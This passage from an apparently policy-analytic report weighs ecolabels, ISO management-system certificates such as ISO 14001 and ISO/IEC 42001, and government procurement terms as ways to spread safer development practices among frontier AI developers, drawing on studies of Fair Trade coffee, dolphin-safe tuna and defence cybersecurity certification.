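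Illinois's audit requirement goes further, because no developer can meet it with paperwork it already has. It is also the kind of rule most exposed to federal objections. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration has asked Congress to override those it considers too burdensome.

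## Ecolabels and fair-trade marks as ways to sell a production quality

Buyers can put pressure on producers where the law does not, if enough of them will pay more for goods made in a better way. Scharpf treated such buyers as exceptions. Economists have since measured how much ethical labels change what people buy and how much of the extra money reaches producers.

### Qualities that a buyer can never check

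Shoppers can judge a coffee's taste by drinking it, but they can't tell from the coffee whether the grower employed children. Economists call this a credence quality, which buyers cannot verify even after using the product. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira explain in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* that a firm that sells bad-tasting coffee loses its repeat customers, but a firm that lies about its growers may not. A dishonest producer can make the same claim as an honest one without paying for better conditions.

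A label shows shoppers how a product was made. It needs a standard that defines the method, someone to check that producers follow it, and a mark that only approved sellers may use. Producers also need a reason to take part, usually a higher price or more sales, and something to lose if they cheat. Fair Trade coffee works roughly like this. The standard bans forced and child labour, restricts hazardous chemicals and generally admits only small family farms that belong to cooperatives. Non-profit organisations inspect the producers, track the coffee through the supply chain and license the logo only to sellers who meet all the requirements. When Hainmueller and colleagues wrote, Fair Trade guaranteed growers $1.35 a pound or the market price, whichever was higher, plus a premium of 20 cents.

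Some hidden qualities are harder to check than others. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) point out that outsiders can detect bias in an AI system if they observe enough of its decisions. They use the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that nobody can identify without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system. Most AI practices that are production rules have this problem, so a label for them would depend entirely on whoever checks them.

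### What shoppers say and what they buy

Surveys suggest strong demand for ethically produced goods. In one, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 instead of $20 for a garment certified as sweatshop-free. In another, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, yet it accounted for only about 3% of the American retail coffee market. Hainmueller and colleagues suspected that people give survey answers that make them look good, so they ran two experiments in 26 New England supermarkets in 2008 and 2009.

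The first experiment tested the label alone. The stores sold two popular Fair Trade coffees loose from bins. The researchers paired similar stores and chose at random which store in each pair would start with a Fair Trade label on those bins. The other store used a label of the same size and colour that carried only the brand name, which controlled for the attention any new label might attract. After four weeks, the stores swapped labels for another four weeks. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label, at the same price.

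In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee did not fall when its price went from $11.99 to $12.99, but sales of the cheaper one dropped by 30% when its price went from $10.99 to $11.99. Some of the cheaper coffee's buyers apparently switched to the only other coffee still selling at $10.99. Past promotions suggested that a 1% change in the price of any of these coffees normally moved sales by about 4% in the opposite direction, so the label seems to have made buyers of the more expensive coffee much less sensitive to price. However, the estimate for that coffee is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a fall in its sales of roughly 12%.

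Scharpf's premise is therefore too strong, but by less than the surveys suggest. Many shoppers will choose the ethical product if it costs no more, and some will pay about 8% extra. The chain's customers were also unusually well informed. In a short survey, 90% of them knew what the Fair Trade label meant, while two national surveys had found that only 23% and 39% of American consumers recognised it.

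### The dolphin-safe label

In April 1990 the three largest American tuna canners, which held 84% of the market according to the USDA Economic Research Service, announced that they would label their tuna dolphin-safe. Other canners soon followed. The term had no standard definition at first, and consumer groups worried that companies were misusing it. Congress then reserved the term for tuna from fishing trips on which an approved observer confirmed that the crew had not used dolphins to catch the fish. Unlike the import ban that a GATT panel ruled against in 1991, the label did not forbid anyone to sell tuna.

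Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, measured the dolphin-safe label's effect using monthly sales data from 3,000 supermarkets between April 1988 and December 1995. They compared spending on canned tuna with spending on luncheon meat, canned red meat and other canned seafood, and allowed for prices, advertising, news coverage and a televised video of dolphins dying in nets. The label's effect grew over about 18 months, perhaps because shoppers took time to notice or believe it. They estimated that by the end of 1995 the label had raised tuna's market share by about 1%.

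Teisl and colleagues valued the label to American tuna buyers at $6 million to $15 million a year, depending on the model, or 6 to 16 cents per household. The estimate is uncertain. Nearly all tuna carried the label after 1990, so they had no unlabelled tuna to compare it with and could not fully separate the label's effect from that of the publicity around it.

Fishing changed far more than one would expect from these amounts. The American fleet killed more than 100,000 dolphins a year on average between 1960 and 1972. By 1991 tuna fishing killed about 25,000 a year, and the number later fell below 5,000. Earlier laws and observer programmes also contributed to the decline. The label covered almost the whole market within months because a few large companies switched when faced with calls for a boycott, so few shoppers ever had to choose between a labelled tin and a cheaper unlabelled one.

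### Where the premium goes

Even when shoppers do pay more, the producer may gain little. de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, studied an association of about 100 coffee cooperatives in Guatemala from 1997 to 2009. All of its coffee was certified, but it could sell only between about an eighth and a quarter of it as Fair Trade, because growers had certified much more coffee than Fair Trade buyers wanted. The net gain on each certified pound is

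*share sold as Fair Trade × premium − cost of certification*.

When the premium was 10 cents a pound and certification cost 3 cents, growers broke even if they sold 30% of their certified coffee as Fair Trade. When the share is higher, more growers have a reason to join, which lowers it. A higher premium also attracts more growers and lowers the share. At the bottom of a slump in coffee prices, from 2001 to 2003, Fair Trade coffee sold for about 60 cents a pound more than other coffee, but the association's premium averaged only about 10 cents per certified pound.

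The association's net gain was 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period, but from 2005 to 2009 it lost 1.2 cents a pound. The certifiers earned a fee for each certificate, so they had no reason to turn growers away. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that most of the premium went to the certifiers.

Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, found somewhat more favourable results using data on every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. Certified mills earned more when the world price fell below the guaranteed minimum, although the estimates imply that they sold only about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fair Trade. Compared with no certification, the average level of certification in a district raised farm owners' incomes by 2.2% and cut those of intermediaries, who are better off, by 2.6%. Unskilled workers, the poorest group and 61% of the people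 in the industry, saw no measurable gain.

These results matter for the spread of process standards because Fair Trade is meant to raise growers' incomes, whereas the premium on organic food has to cover the extra cost of organic farming. If too many producers join a label like organic, the premium no longer covers that cost, and they have a reason to go back to the cheaper method.

Labels also compete with one another. Whole Foods created its own "Whole Trade" mark, and the American Fair Trade body left the international organisation to certify more kinds of farm. Shoppers can seldom tell a demanding mark from an easy one, so producers may choose the easy one. An accurate label can also be pointless. Brown found, for example, that nearly all canned tuna in Britain carried a dolphin-safe label, although almost all of it was skipjack, which was not involved in the dolphin problem.

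### Marks and ratings for AI development

The closest thing to a fair-trade mark for AI comes from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies companies that respect creators' rights in their training data. To earn its *Licensed Model Certification*, a developer may use only data that it owns, has licensed, or can use freely because the data is openly licensed or out of copyright. Fairly Trained does not give the certificate to developers that rely on "fair use", an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without consent. The first nine certified companies made image, music and singing-voice generators. Five more followed, one of them with a language model.

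Fairly Trained's certificate has a clear standard, but the review is light. A company describes its data and record-keeping in writing, answers any questions and is reviewed again each year. It is also expected to report any changes in its practices. Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors gather their own evidence, since applicants may mislead them. If Fairly Trained learns that a company no longer qualifies, it can withdraw the certificate without a refund, but the annual fee is at most $6,000, so the main penalty is embarrassment. Musicians provide some protection against cheating, because anyone who recognises their song in a model's output has a strong reason to complain.

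Even this fairly simple claim can be hard to verify. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that an image generator may combine three models, each trained on different data and some made by other companies. The developer has to account for all of them.

Unlike certification, a rating does not require a company to apply, so careless companies cannot opt out. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts used public material and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered.

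These grades are of limited use to a customer who wants safer development. They combine production practices such as whistleblower protection, product qualities such as watermarks and safety benchmark scores, and the company's military contracts. No indicator specifically covers the security of model weights, although the grades for safety frameworks may take it into account. The Future of Life Institute itself calls companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to what they do, and its experts could not inspect the companies to check. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the results as raising a question for business customers about their suppliers, but cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

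### Who would pay for safer development

No field experiment like the one with coffee seems to have tested whether people choose, or pay more for, an AI model because its developer took more care. A company that resells several developers' models could run one by showing some users a safety mark and others a plain label. Until then, the coffee results are a rough guide.

Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $200 a year, and safer development would cost it $100 million a year. If 3% of subscribers, about Fair Trade's share of the coffee market, paid 8% more, they would add $4.8 million a year, less than a twentieth of the cost. If a safety mark instead attracted 10% more subscribers at the old price, revenue would rise by $200 million a year, and the developer would come out ahead if serving the new subscribers cost less than $100 million.

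A mark is therefore more likely to pay for itself through extra customers than through a higher price. Most of those customers would come from rivals, though, and the advantage would shrink once the rivals had the mark too. Developers would then have to keep the mark to avoid losing customers, so a label can spread a practice without anyone paying a premium. The tuna canners are an encouraging precedent because the frontier AI market is also concentrated. If three or four developers adopted a mark under public pressure, it would cover a large part of the market.

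But AI customers have less reason to care than this comparison suggests, because most of the benefit of better security, like that of clean exhaust, goes to people other than the buyer. Coffee drinkers may get some satisfaction from helping a poor farmer, but it is harder to get that from slightly lowering the chance of theft from a data centre.

Business customers have a selfish interest in some development practices. A publisher that uses a model trained on licensed data has less reason to fear copyright claims, and a bank wants to know that the model handling its accounts has been tested. Demand for labels is probably strongest where careful development also protects the buyer, and weakest for precautions against model theft, escape or loss of control.

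### Which practices a label could cover

A label is most credible when it describes something that has already happened, leaves records and would be risky to lie about. The dolphin-safe label met these conditions only because an observer sailed with the boat. The table applies the same conditions to training data and six of the production practices discussed earlier.

| Practice | What a checker could examine | Could a label be credible? |
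|---|---|---|
| Licensed training data | Contracts and training records | Yes, especially if the checker can inspect the records directly |
| Third-party testing | The tester's own report | Yes, if it names the version tested and the developer cannot suppress it |
| Published system cards | The card itself | Yes for publication, but not for accuracy |
| Weight security | Systems and staff practices, on repeated visits | Partly, because defences change and a theft may go unnoticed |
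| Whistleblower protection | The written policy and interviews with staff | Yes for the policy, but hardly for the practice |
| Internal-deployment controls | Logs of how staff use unreleased models | Only with an observer inside the company |
| Commitments to pause | The promise | No |

A label for a whistleblower policy would not be enough, because a company may act against its own policy. A certifier that read only Meta's written policy would have approved it, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it reasonable marks. But they also found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company.

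Third-party testing is the most promising candidate for a mark among the safety practices, because the tester can publish its own account of what it did. The mark should name the tester, the model version and the dangers tested for. A mark that only called the model "safe" would repeat the problem of the early dolphin-safe labels, which each company could define for itself. If developers choose and pay their testers, a tester that often fails models may also lose business, much as a coffee certifier loses a fee when it turns a grower away.

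Model-weight security and internal controls depend on the whole company's daily practices, so certifying the company would suit them better than labelling a single model.

A promise to pause is a poor subject for a label, because nobody can check it until the time comes to pause, and the company may have changed it by then. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A label can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In 1997 Congress passed a law to loosen the definition of "dolphin safe" to let crews surround dolphins with nets as long as they killed none, and Teisl and colleagues expected that shoppers might take time to adjust.

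## Management-system certificates, from ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001

Auditors already certify whole companies against management-system standards on a large scale, mainly for business customers rather than shoppers. These standards cover how an organisation sets goals, assigns duties and reviews itself, but they don't set a fixed level of performance. They come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva body whose members are national standards institutes. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers the environment, and ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in December 2023, covers artificial intelligence. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it included.

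### What an auditor certifies

To earn an ISO 14001 certificate, a factory first reviews its environmental practices. It then adopts an action plan, decides who is responsible for what, and sets up a way to correct problems. The factory has to commit itself to improving its environmental record, and the management system counts as evidence of that commitment. It does not have to show that the record has improved, as *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) explains. A factory that emits 100 tonnes of solvent a year and aims for 95 can hold the same certificate as a neighbour that emits 10 tonnes and aims for 9.

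Outside auditors, called certification bodies, issue the certificates, not ISO. A company may declare for itself that it meets the standard, but ISO encourages it to hire an auditor. An accreditation body checks the auditor's competence. DQS (2026), for example, announced in August that it was the first German certifier accredited for the new edition of ISO 14001. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work under an arrangement that Global ACI now runs. As with the coffee certifiers, the company being checked pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

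Google's ISO 9001 certificate illustrates what customers can learn from certification. It lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between, and covers only software development, deployment and support for business customers of Google's cloud and office products. The auditor, EY CertifyPoint (2026), warns on the certificate that auditors examine only samples, so the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Google also may not use it to label products.

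Certification is still a burden. Potoski and Prakash cite costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility to set up an environmental management system and have an outsider audit it. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told them that large facilities spend about $1 million on average. The audit may also uncover violations for which regulators can punish the company.

### How ISO 14001 spread

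ISO launched ISO 14001, which multinational companies had helped develop, in October 1996. By 2000, about 23,000 facilities held certificates. At the end of 2025 there were 739,390 certificates covering about 1.25 million sites. The number of certificates was 9% higher than the 676,232 in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). Some of that increase may reflect better records, because accredited certifiers have had to report to a central database only since October 2024.

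Early uptake of ISO 14001 was uneven. In December 2001 Japan had 5,556 certified facilities, while the much larger United States had fewer than 2,000. Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?*, compared 59 countries and found more certificates where a country's trading partners had adopted the standard. Certificates were also more common where governments set strict environmental rules but enforced them flexibly, with little litigation. An outside audit is riskier for a company that expects lawsuits.

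Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years, because a comparison of countries at one time cannot show whether the customers adopted the standard first. They found that trade encouraged companies to seek certificates if their country's main export markets had adopted the standard. Greenhill and colleagues, including Prakash, later found a similar pattern in labour laws.

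Ford and General Motors announced that their first-tier suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates by 2003 or 2004. Suppliers then had to get certified or risk losing the business, even in countries with weak environmental law.

Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, so an independent review of the whole literature is useful. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019) used meta-regression, which statistically compares the results of many studies, to test whether exporting makes a company more likely to seek a certificate. They found substantial publication bias, meaning that journals tend to favour positive results, which can exaggerate an effect or suggest one that does not exist. After correcting for this bias, they still found an effect. We can therefore be fairly confident that exporting encourages certification, but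 less confident about the size of the effect reported in any single published study. Their question differs slightly from Prakash and Potoski's because it concerns how much a company exports, not which countries it exports to.

*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013) studied 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. It found that customers and investors from countries with many certificates led companies to seek their own only if those companies were in countries with poor regulatory governance, measured by corruption. Foreign buyers may use the certificate as a substitute for a government inspector, which would make it less useful to them in countries where they already trust the inspector.

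### Why a process standard could trade up

ISO 14001 is a very pure process standard, because inspecting a brake pad doesn't reveal whether its maker has a certified management system. Yet it spread through trade, as the California effect predicts for product standards. In the earlier factory example, by contrast, the foreign rival ignored the strict state's rule because it lost no sales by ignoring it.

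Suppose a carmaker in the strict state buys 30,000 of the rival's 100,000 units and will stop unless the rival gets a certificate. The certificate costs $60,000 a year. The rival gets it because it earns $5 a unit and would lose $150,000 without the carmaker. The management system applies to the whole factory, so the other 70,000 units also come from a certified site, although their buyers didn't ask for a certificate.

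Contrary to the premise that buyers do not care about production, the carmaker does care, and it relies on an auditor instead of inspecting the factory itself. But the rival has paid $60,000 for a management system, while the strict state's own factory pays $1.0 million a year to meet the $10-a-unit rule. If the carmaker had required the rival to meet that rule too, the rival would have given up the sale. ISO 14001 could spread so far partly because it does not require a particular level of cleanliness, which is the most expensive part of environmental protection to achieve.

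### Whether certified factories behaved better

Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study covered 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of air-pollution rules. Simply comparing certified and uncertified facilities could mislead, because well-run companies might be more likely to seek certificates. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated which facilities would get certified, using their size, emissions, inspections and record in 1995 and 1996, mostly before the standard existed, and then estimated the effect of certification on compliance.

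According to the model, certified facilities spent about 25 fewer days a year in breach than they would have without certification. The unadjusted averages were 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on how the model adjusts for which facilities join. Potoski and Prakash got similar results from several other statistical models, but they acknowledge that other voluntary programmes the same facilities had joined may account for some of the benefit.

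The facilities most likely to join had middling compliance records. Those that always complied had little to gain, and those that never did may have found the standard too demanding. The estimated benefit was also somewhat smaller among facilities with perfect records. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system helps companies that break rules through ignorance, while the outside audit discourages those that break them on purpose.

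They do not claim that the certificate would work without strong laws. They measured compliance with limits that the government had already set. A management system can help a factory service its filters on schedule, but someone else has to set the pollution limits.

Evidence on pollution itself is weaker. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, used data from 1991 to 2005 on sulphur dioxide emissions in 138 countries and water pollution in 72. A 1% rise in certification went with a fall of about 0.064% in sulphur dioxide emissions. At that rate, doubling the number of certificates would correspond to a fall of about 4%. They found no significant link with water pollution. They had expected a weaker effect there because water pollution is harder to see and so gets less attention from companies, regulators and campaigners. If that explanation is right, certified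 companies improve most where outsiders are already watching, and certification may do less for practices hidden inside an AI company.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, had a worse record. Like ISO 14001, the programme is built around an environmental management system. The American trade association requires its members to join and threatens to expel those that consistently fall short. But according to Potoski and Prakash's summary, a 2000 study by King and Lenox found that the programme did not appear to reduce members' emissions. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 was more effective. That is plausible, but the two programmes differ in many other ways, and the studies measured pollution for Responsible Care but compliance for ISO 14001.

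Companies can also hold a certificate without following the standard. ISO 14001 is open to companies with poor records, and Potoski and Prakash found no penalty for members who fall short, apart from the risk of failing the next audit. Forgery is a separate problem. IAF (2024), the accreditation forum that preceded Global ACI, estimated that the staff of its certificate database detected 20,000 fakes a year. It also warned that some companies pay for audits that look the same on the surface but have much less oversight. Neither forgery figures nor average effects show how many genuine certificates belong to companies that don't follow the standard. A modest average improvement could mean that every certified factory improved a little, or that some improved a lot and the rest only did the paperwork.

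### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

*ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction to the standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them. The standard's first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The other seven contain the requirements, in the same order as in ISO 14001.

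| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Define what the management system covers and whose expectations matter | Whether to include training and unreleased models |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Who may approve a launch |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people and society, decide how to treat the risks, and set objectives | How much risk is acceptable |
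| 7. Support | Provide resources, skilled staff and records | How many people work on safety |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | How often to repeat them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system | What to measure, and how |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Which remedy is enough |

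An annex lists controls that the organisation must consider, on matters such as data quality, the AI life cycle and supplier relations. The organisation may leave out a control if it explains why in a statement of applicability. According to the online guide *ISO/IEC 42001*, the annex has 38 controls but leaves technical security to another standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the standard makes no specific AI control compulsory.

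Auditors are fairly new to AI management systems. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its requirements for the bodies that audit them, only in 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates the start of credible certification to the second half of that year. Several large companies had already obtained certificates by then.

### Which AI developers hold a certificate

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. The certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Auditors had no findings at the first surveillance audit a year later. Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate in December 2024, and Google now lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app as certified.

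OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader scope, covering the company's consumer and business products and models in its role as "an AI producer and AI provider". That wording could include how OpenAI develops the models it sells, but whether it includes models that only its own staff use is less clear. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows customers which audits cover each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the certificate but does not describe its scope.

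At least four large AI companies adopted the standard within about two years of its publication, although no law required it. Smaller suppliers have done the same. In *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, Lagonsin (2026) describes a South Korean maker of biometric door locks whose auditor examined its policies, accountability, risk controls and oversight. Lagonsin writes that the certificate may ease purchasing checks by governments, hospitals and banks. ISO's annual survey first covered the AI standard in its 2025 edition, so researchers will soon be able to track the standard's spread by country, as they did with ISO 14001.

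### Comparison with a frontier safety framework

Unlike a frontier safety framework, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability thresholds. Suppose two developers each discover that their new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. One withholds its model, while the other records the danger, has its senior managers accept the risk, and releases its model. Both could keep their certificates if each followed its own procedures.

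The standard also gives little detail on how to test, and it contains no promise to pause. Its annex calls for the organisation to define how it will check that an AI system works as intended, which a company could do without looking for dangerous capabilities or inviting an outside tester.

ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, is also a management-system standard. It requires a company to assess and treat its security risks but does not specify which attackers the company must be able to stop, so it does not ensure that model weights are well protected either. OpenAI's certificate covers the systems that support its API and two ChatGPT services. It is some evidence that OpenAI handles customer data carefully, but it does not establish that OpenAI could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

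Of the frontier safety practices, whistleblowing most closely matches ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard's annex includes a control on how staff can report concerns. The standard could also cover internal deployment, since it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. But a company that limits its certificate to products on sale excludes the models its engineers use before release.

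The standard is stronger than most frameworks in one respect, because outside auditors regularly check whether the company does what it has written down. A developer could combine the two by making its framework's thresholds the objectives of its management system. The auditor would then check whether the developer had run the tests and applied the safeguards it had promised. This would suit laws like California's, which require a developer to follow its own published framework. However, the auditor would need expertise in dangerous-capability testing that an ordinary certifier is unlikely to have.

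### The AI Act's own standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies write harmonised standards for the Act at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company this presumption.

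The EU AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to run a quality-management system. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation start from its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate standard, EN 18286, for the Act's quality-management requirement.

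A developer of general-purpose models can reuse the records it keeps for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to answer the AI Office's questions, but the certificate does not replace the specific commitments in the Code of Practice. A future harmonised standard that included fixed tests or security levels could do more than ISO/IEC 42001 to spread those practices, because a company that ignored it would have to justify itself to a regulator that can fine it.

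### Whether the ISO 14001 pattern will repeat

ISO/IEC 42001 has several of the features that helped ISO 14001 spread. A company can use one management system for customers in every country, and the cost is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in sales. Business buyers cannot see how a supplier governs its AI, so an auditor's report is useful to them. ISO 14001 spread mainly through supply chains, and AI suppliers have supply chains too. A bank may ask for a certificate from the company that sells it a chatbot, and that company may ask for one from the developer of the underlying model.

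Most buyers of frontier AI have less bargaining power than Ford, however. Ford could threaten to replace a maker of door handles, but a handful of frontier developers sell to millions of customers, so a small software company has little leverage over OpenAI. Only very large buyers, such as governments and cloud companies, could use contract terms to demand more than a developer already offers. Potoski and Prakash also expected certificates to matter most to companies without a well-known brand, which describes Suprema better than Google.

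Berliner and Prakash's result is harder to apply. The United States is not notably corrupt, which suggests that foreign customers should put little pressure on American developers to get certified. But if certificates matter where buyers cannot rely on a regulator, the lack of a federal law on AI development could have the same effect as corrupt inspectors. European customers might then value certification more for a company in San Francisco than for one in Paris, where the government already supervises developers.

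ISO/IEC 42001 will most likely become common among companies that sell AI to other businesses, especially exporters, and improve their record-keeping and perhaps their compliance with existing law. It will probably do much less for dangerous-capability testing, weight security or restraint in releasing models, because the standard does not require a particular level of any of these and developers choose the scope. Foreign customers could get more from it by asking which parts of the company the auditor examined and refusing a certificate that covers only the finished product.

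## Procurement terms as a way to spread development commitments

A government that buys AI can ask for more than a management-system certificate, because it can write its own requirements into the contract and stop paying a supplier that breaks them. It doesn't need a new AI law to do this, and it has power over a foreign developer only because the developer wants to make the sale.

Trade law also gives governments more freedom as buyers than as regulators, so the premise that states cannot refuse goods because of how they were made is weakest when the state is the buyer. The GATT's rule on equal treatment of imports exempts goods that a government buys for its own use. A separate WTO agreement on procurement binds only the countries that have joined it, and it treats production methods as an ordinary part of a tender specification.

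### How a contract reaches a supplier's suppliers

In a tender, a buyer can make a production practice either a condition of entry, which excludes every bidder without it, or an award criterion, which earns bidders points in addition to those for price. Suppose a city gives up to 80 points for price and 20 for development practices. The lowest bid gets all 80 price points, and a bid 10% higher gets 73. A careless developer with the lowest bid scores 5 for its practices, for a total of 85. A careful rival that bids 10% more scores 18 for its practices and wins with 91.

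European law limits what such criteria can cover. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch province that had asked for fair-trade coffee in its vending machines. The court accepted fair trade as an award criterion, even though it does not change the coffee itself, but did not let the province require a particular label. The EU's 2014 procurement directive confirmed that criteria may concern the production process of what is being bought, but its preamble rules out criteria on a bidder's general corporate policy. A European ministry could therefore award points for how a developer tested the model it is offering, but probably not for how it monitors a model it never intends to sell.

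A contract makes the winning supplier's promises enforceable. The buyer can reserve the right to audit practices that outsiders cannot see, though a buyer without technical staff may never use it. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies to the federal government about compliance can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered, which gives people inside the company a reason to reveal what an outside inspector would miss.

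Flow-down requires the main supplier to copy the buyer's clause into its contracts with subcontractors, who copy it into theirs. A company in Turin that designs a bracket for an American military aircraft may have to follow a Pentagon rule without dealing with the Pentagon. The clause stops spreading when it reaches a supplier that is strong enough to refuse it or that has no contract with anyone.

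Whether a developer accepts a clause depends on what the sale is worth. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual sales and a 20% profit margin has a government contract worth $200 million a year, which earns it $40 million. If the contract requires capability tests that cost $20 million, it is still profitable, and all the developer's other customers get a tested model too. But if the contract requires a delay before every launch, and the delays cost the developer 2% of its other sales, it would lose about $79 million in profit and should turn the contract down.

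### Cybersecurity certificates for American defence contractors

The US defence department has tried to spread a process standard this way on a very large scale. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to contractors and subcontractors, including foreign ones, that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. At the second of its three levels, a company must meet 110 security requirements on matters such as who can log in and how staff respond to a break-in. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, CMMC sets the requirements itself.

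The department had required contractors to take most of these measures since 2017, but let them assess their own compliance. In its 2024 rule, the department expected about 76,600 companies to need a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, which they would have to renew every three years. It estimated that the assessment would cost a small company about $105,000, in addition to the cost of the security measures.

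*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the CMMC programme had around 100 assessors and needed thousands. With the programme fully in force, each of those 100 would have had to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

The department had planned to start requiring outside certificates widely in November 2026. In July it suspended the plan after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). Self-assessments remain compulsory (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*), but they seem to be unreliable. Contractors' scores have reached a record high, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault,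 2026) reports that contractors themselves doubt them.

The programme still changed behaviour. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one after the suspension. The survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than the average contractor. Some *de jure* spread has also occurred. In 2025 Canada began a certification programme for its own defence suppliers with closely matching requirements, partly so that they could keep bidding for allied contracts.

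A similar scheme for frontier AI would avoid the worst of these problems. It would cover a handful of rich developers instead of tens of thousands of companies, and those developers could easily afford a $105,000 assessment. The shortage of assessors might remain, because few people know how to judge whether a developer could keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights.

### What AI contracts ask for

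The basic American guidance on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office. It requires agencies to test AI systems before buying them, as far as practicable, and to write continued testing into the contract. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use their own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. Contracts must also prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

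The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, went further in March 2026 with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The table compares the clause's main terms with those of other buyers and marks whether each term concerns how the product behaves or what the supplier does.

| Term | Where it appears | What it governs |
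|---|---|---|
| The agency tests the system on its own data | Vought | Product |
| Answers must be truthful and non-partisan | GSA | Product |
| The system may not refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies | GSA | Product |
| No training on government data without consent | Vought, GSA | Conduct |
| The supplier limits and logs staff access to government data | GSA | Conduct |
| The supplier reports security incidents within 72 hours | GSA | Conduct |
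| The supplier provides system cards or similar documents on request | GSA | Conduct, partly visible |
| Preference for American AI, or a ban on foreign AI | Vought, GSA | Origin |
| Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | EU model clauses | Both |
| Bidders declare their use of generative AI | California's purchasing guidelines | Conduct |
| Security reports and ISO certificates | Company purchasing | Conduct |

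The EU's model contract clauses, revised in 2025, are voluntary. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the AI Act's requirements for those systems into contractual obligations to the buyer and gives the buyer a right to audit. A lighter version covers other systems. California's 2024 guidelines require a state agency's chief information officer to assess the risks before the agency buys generative AI.

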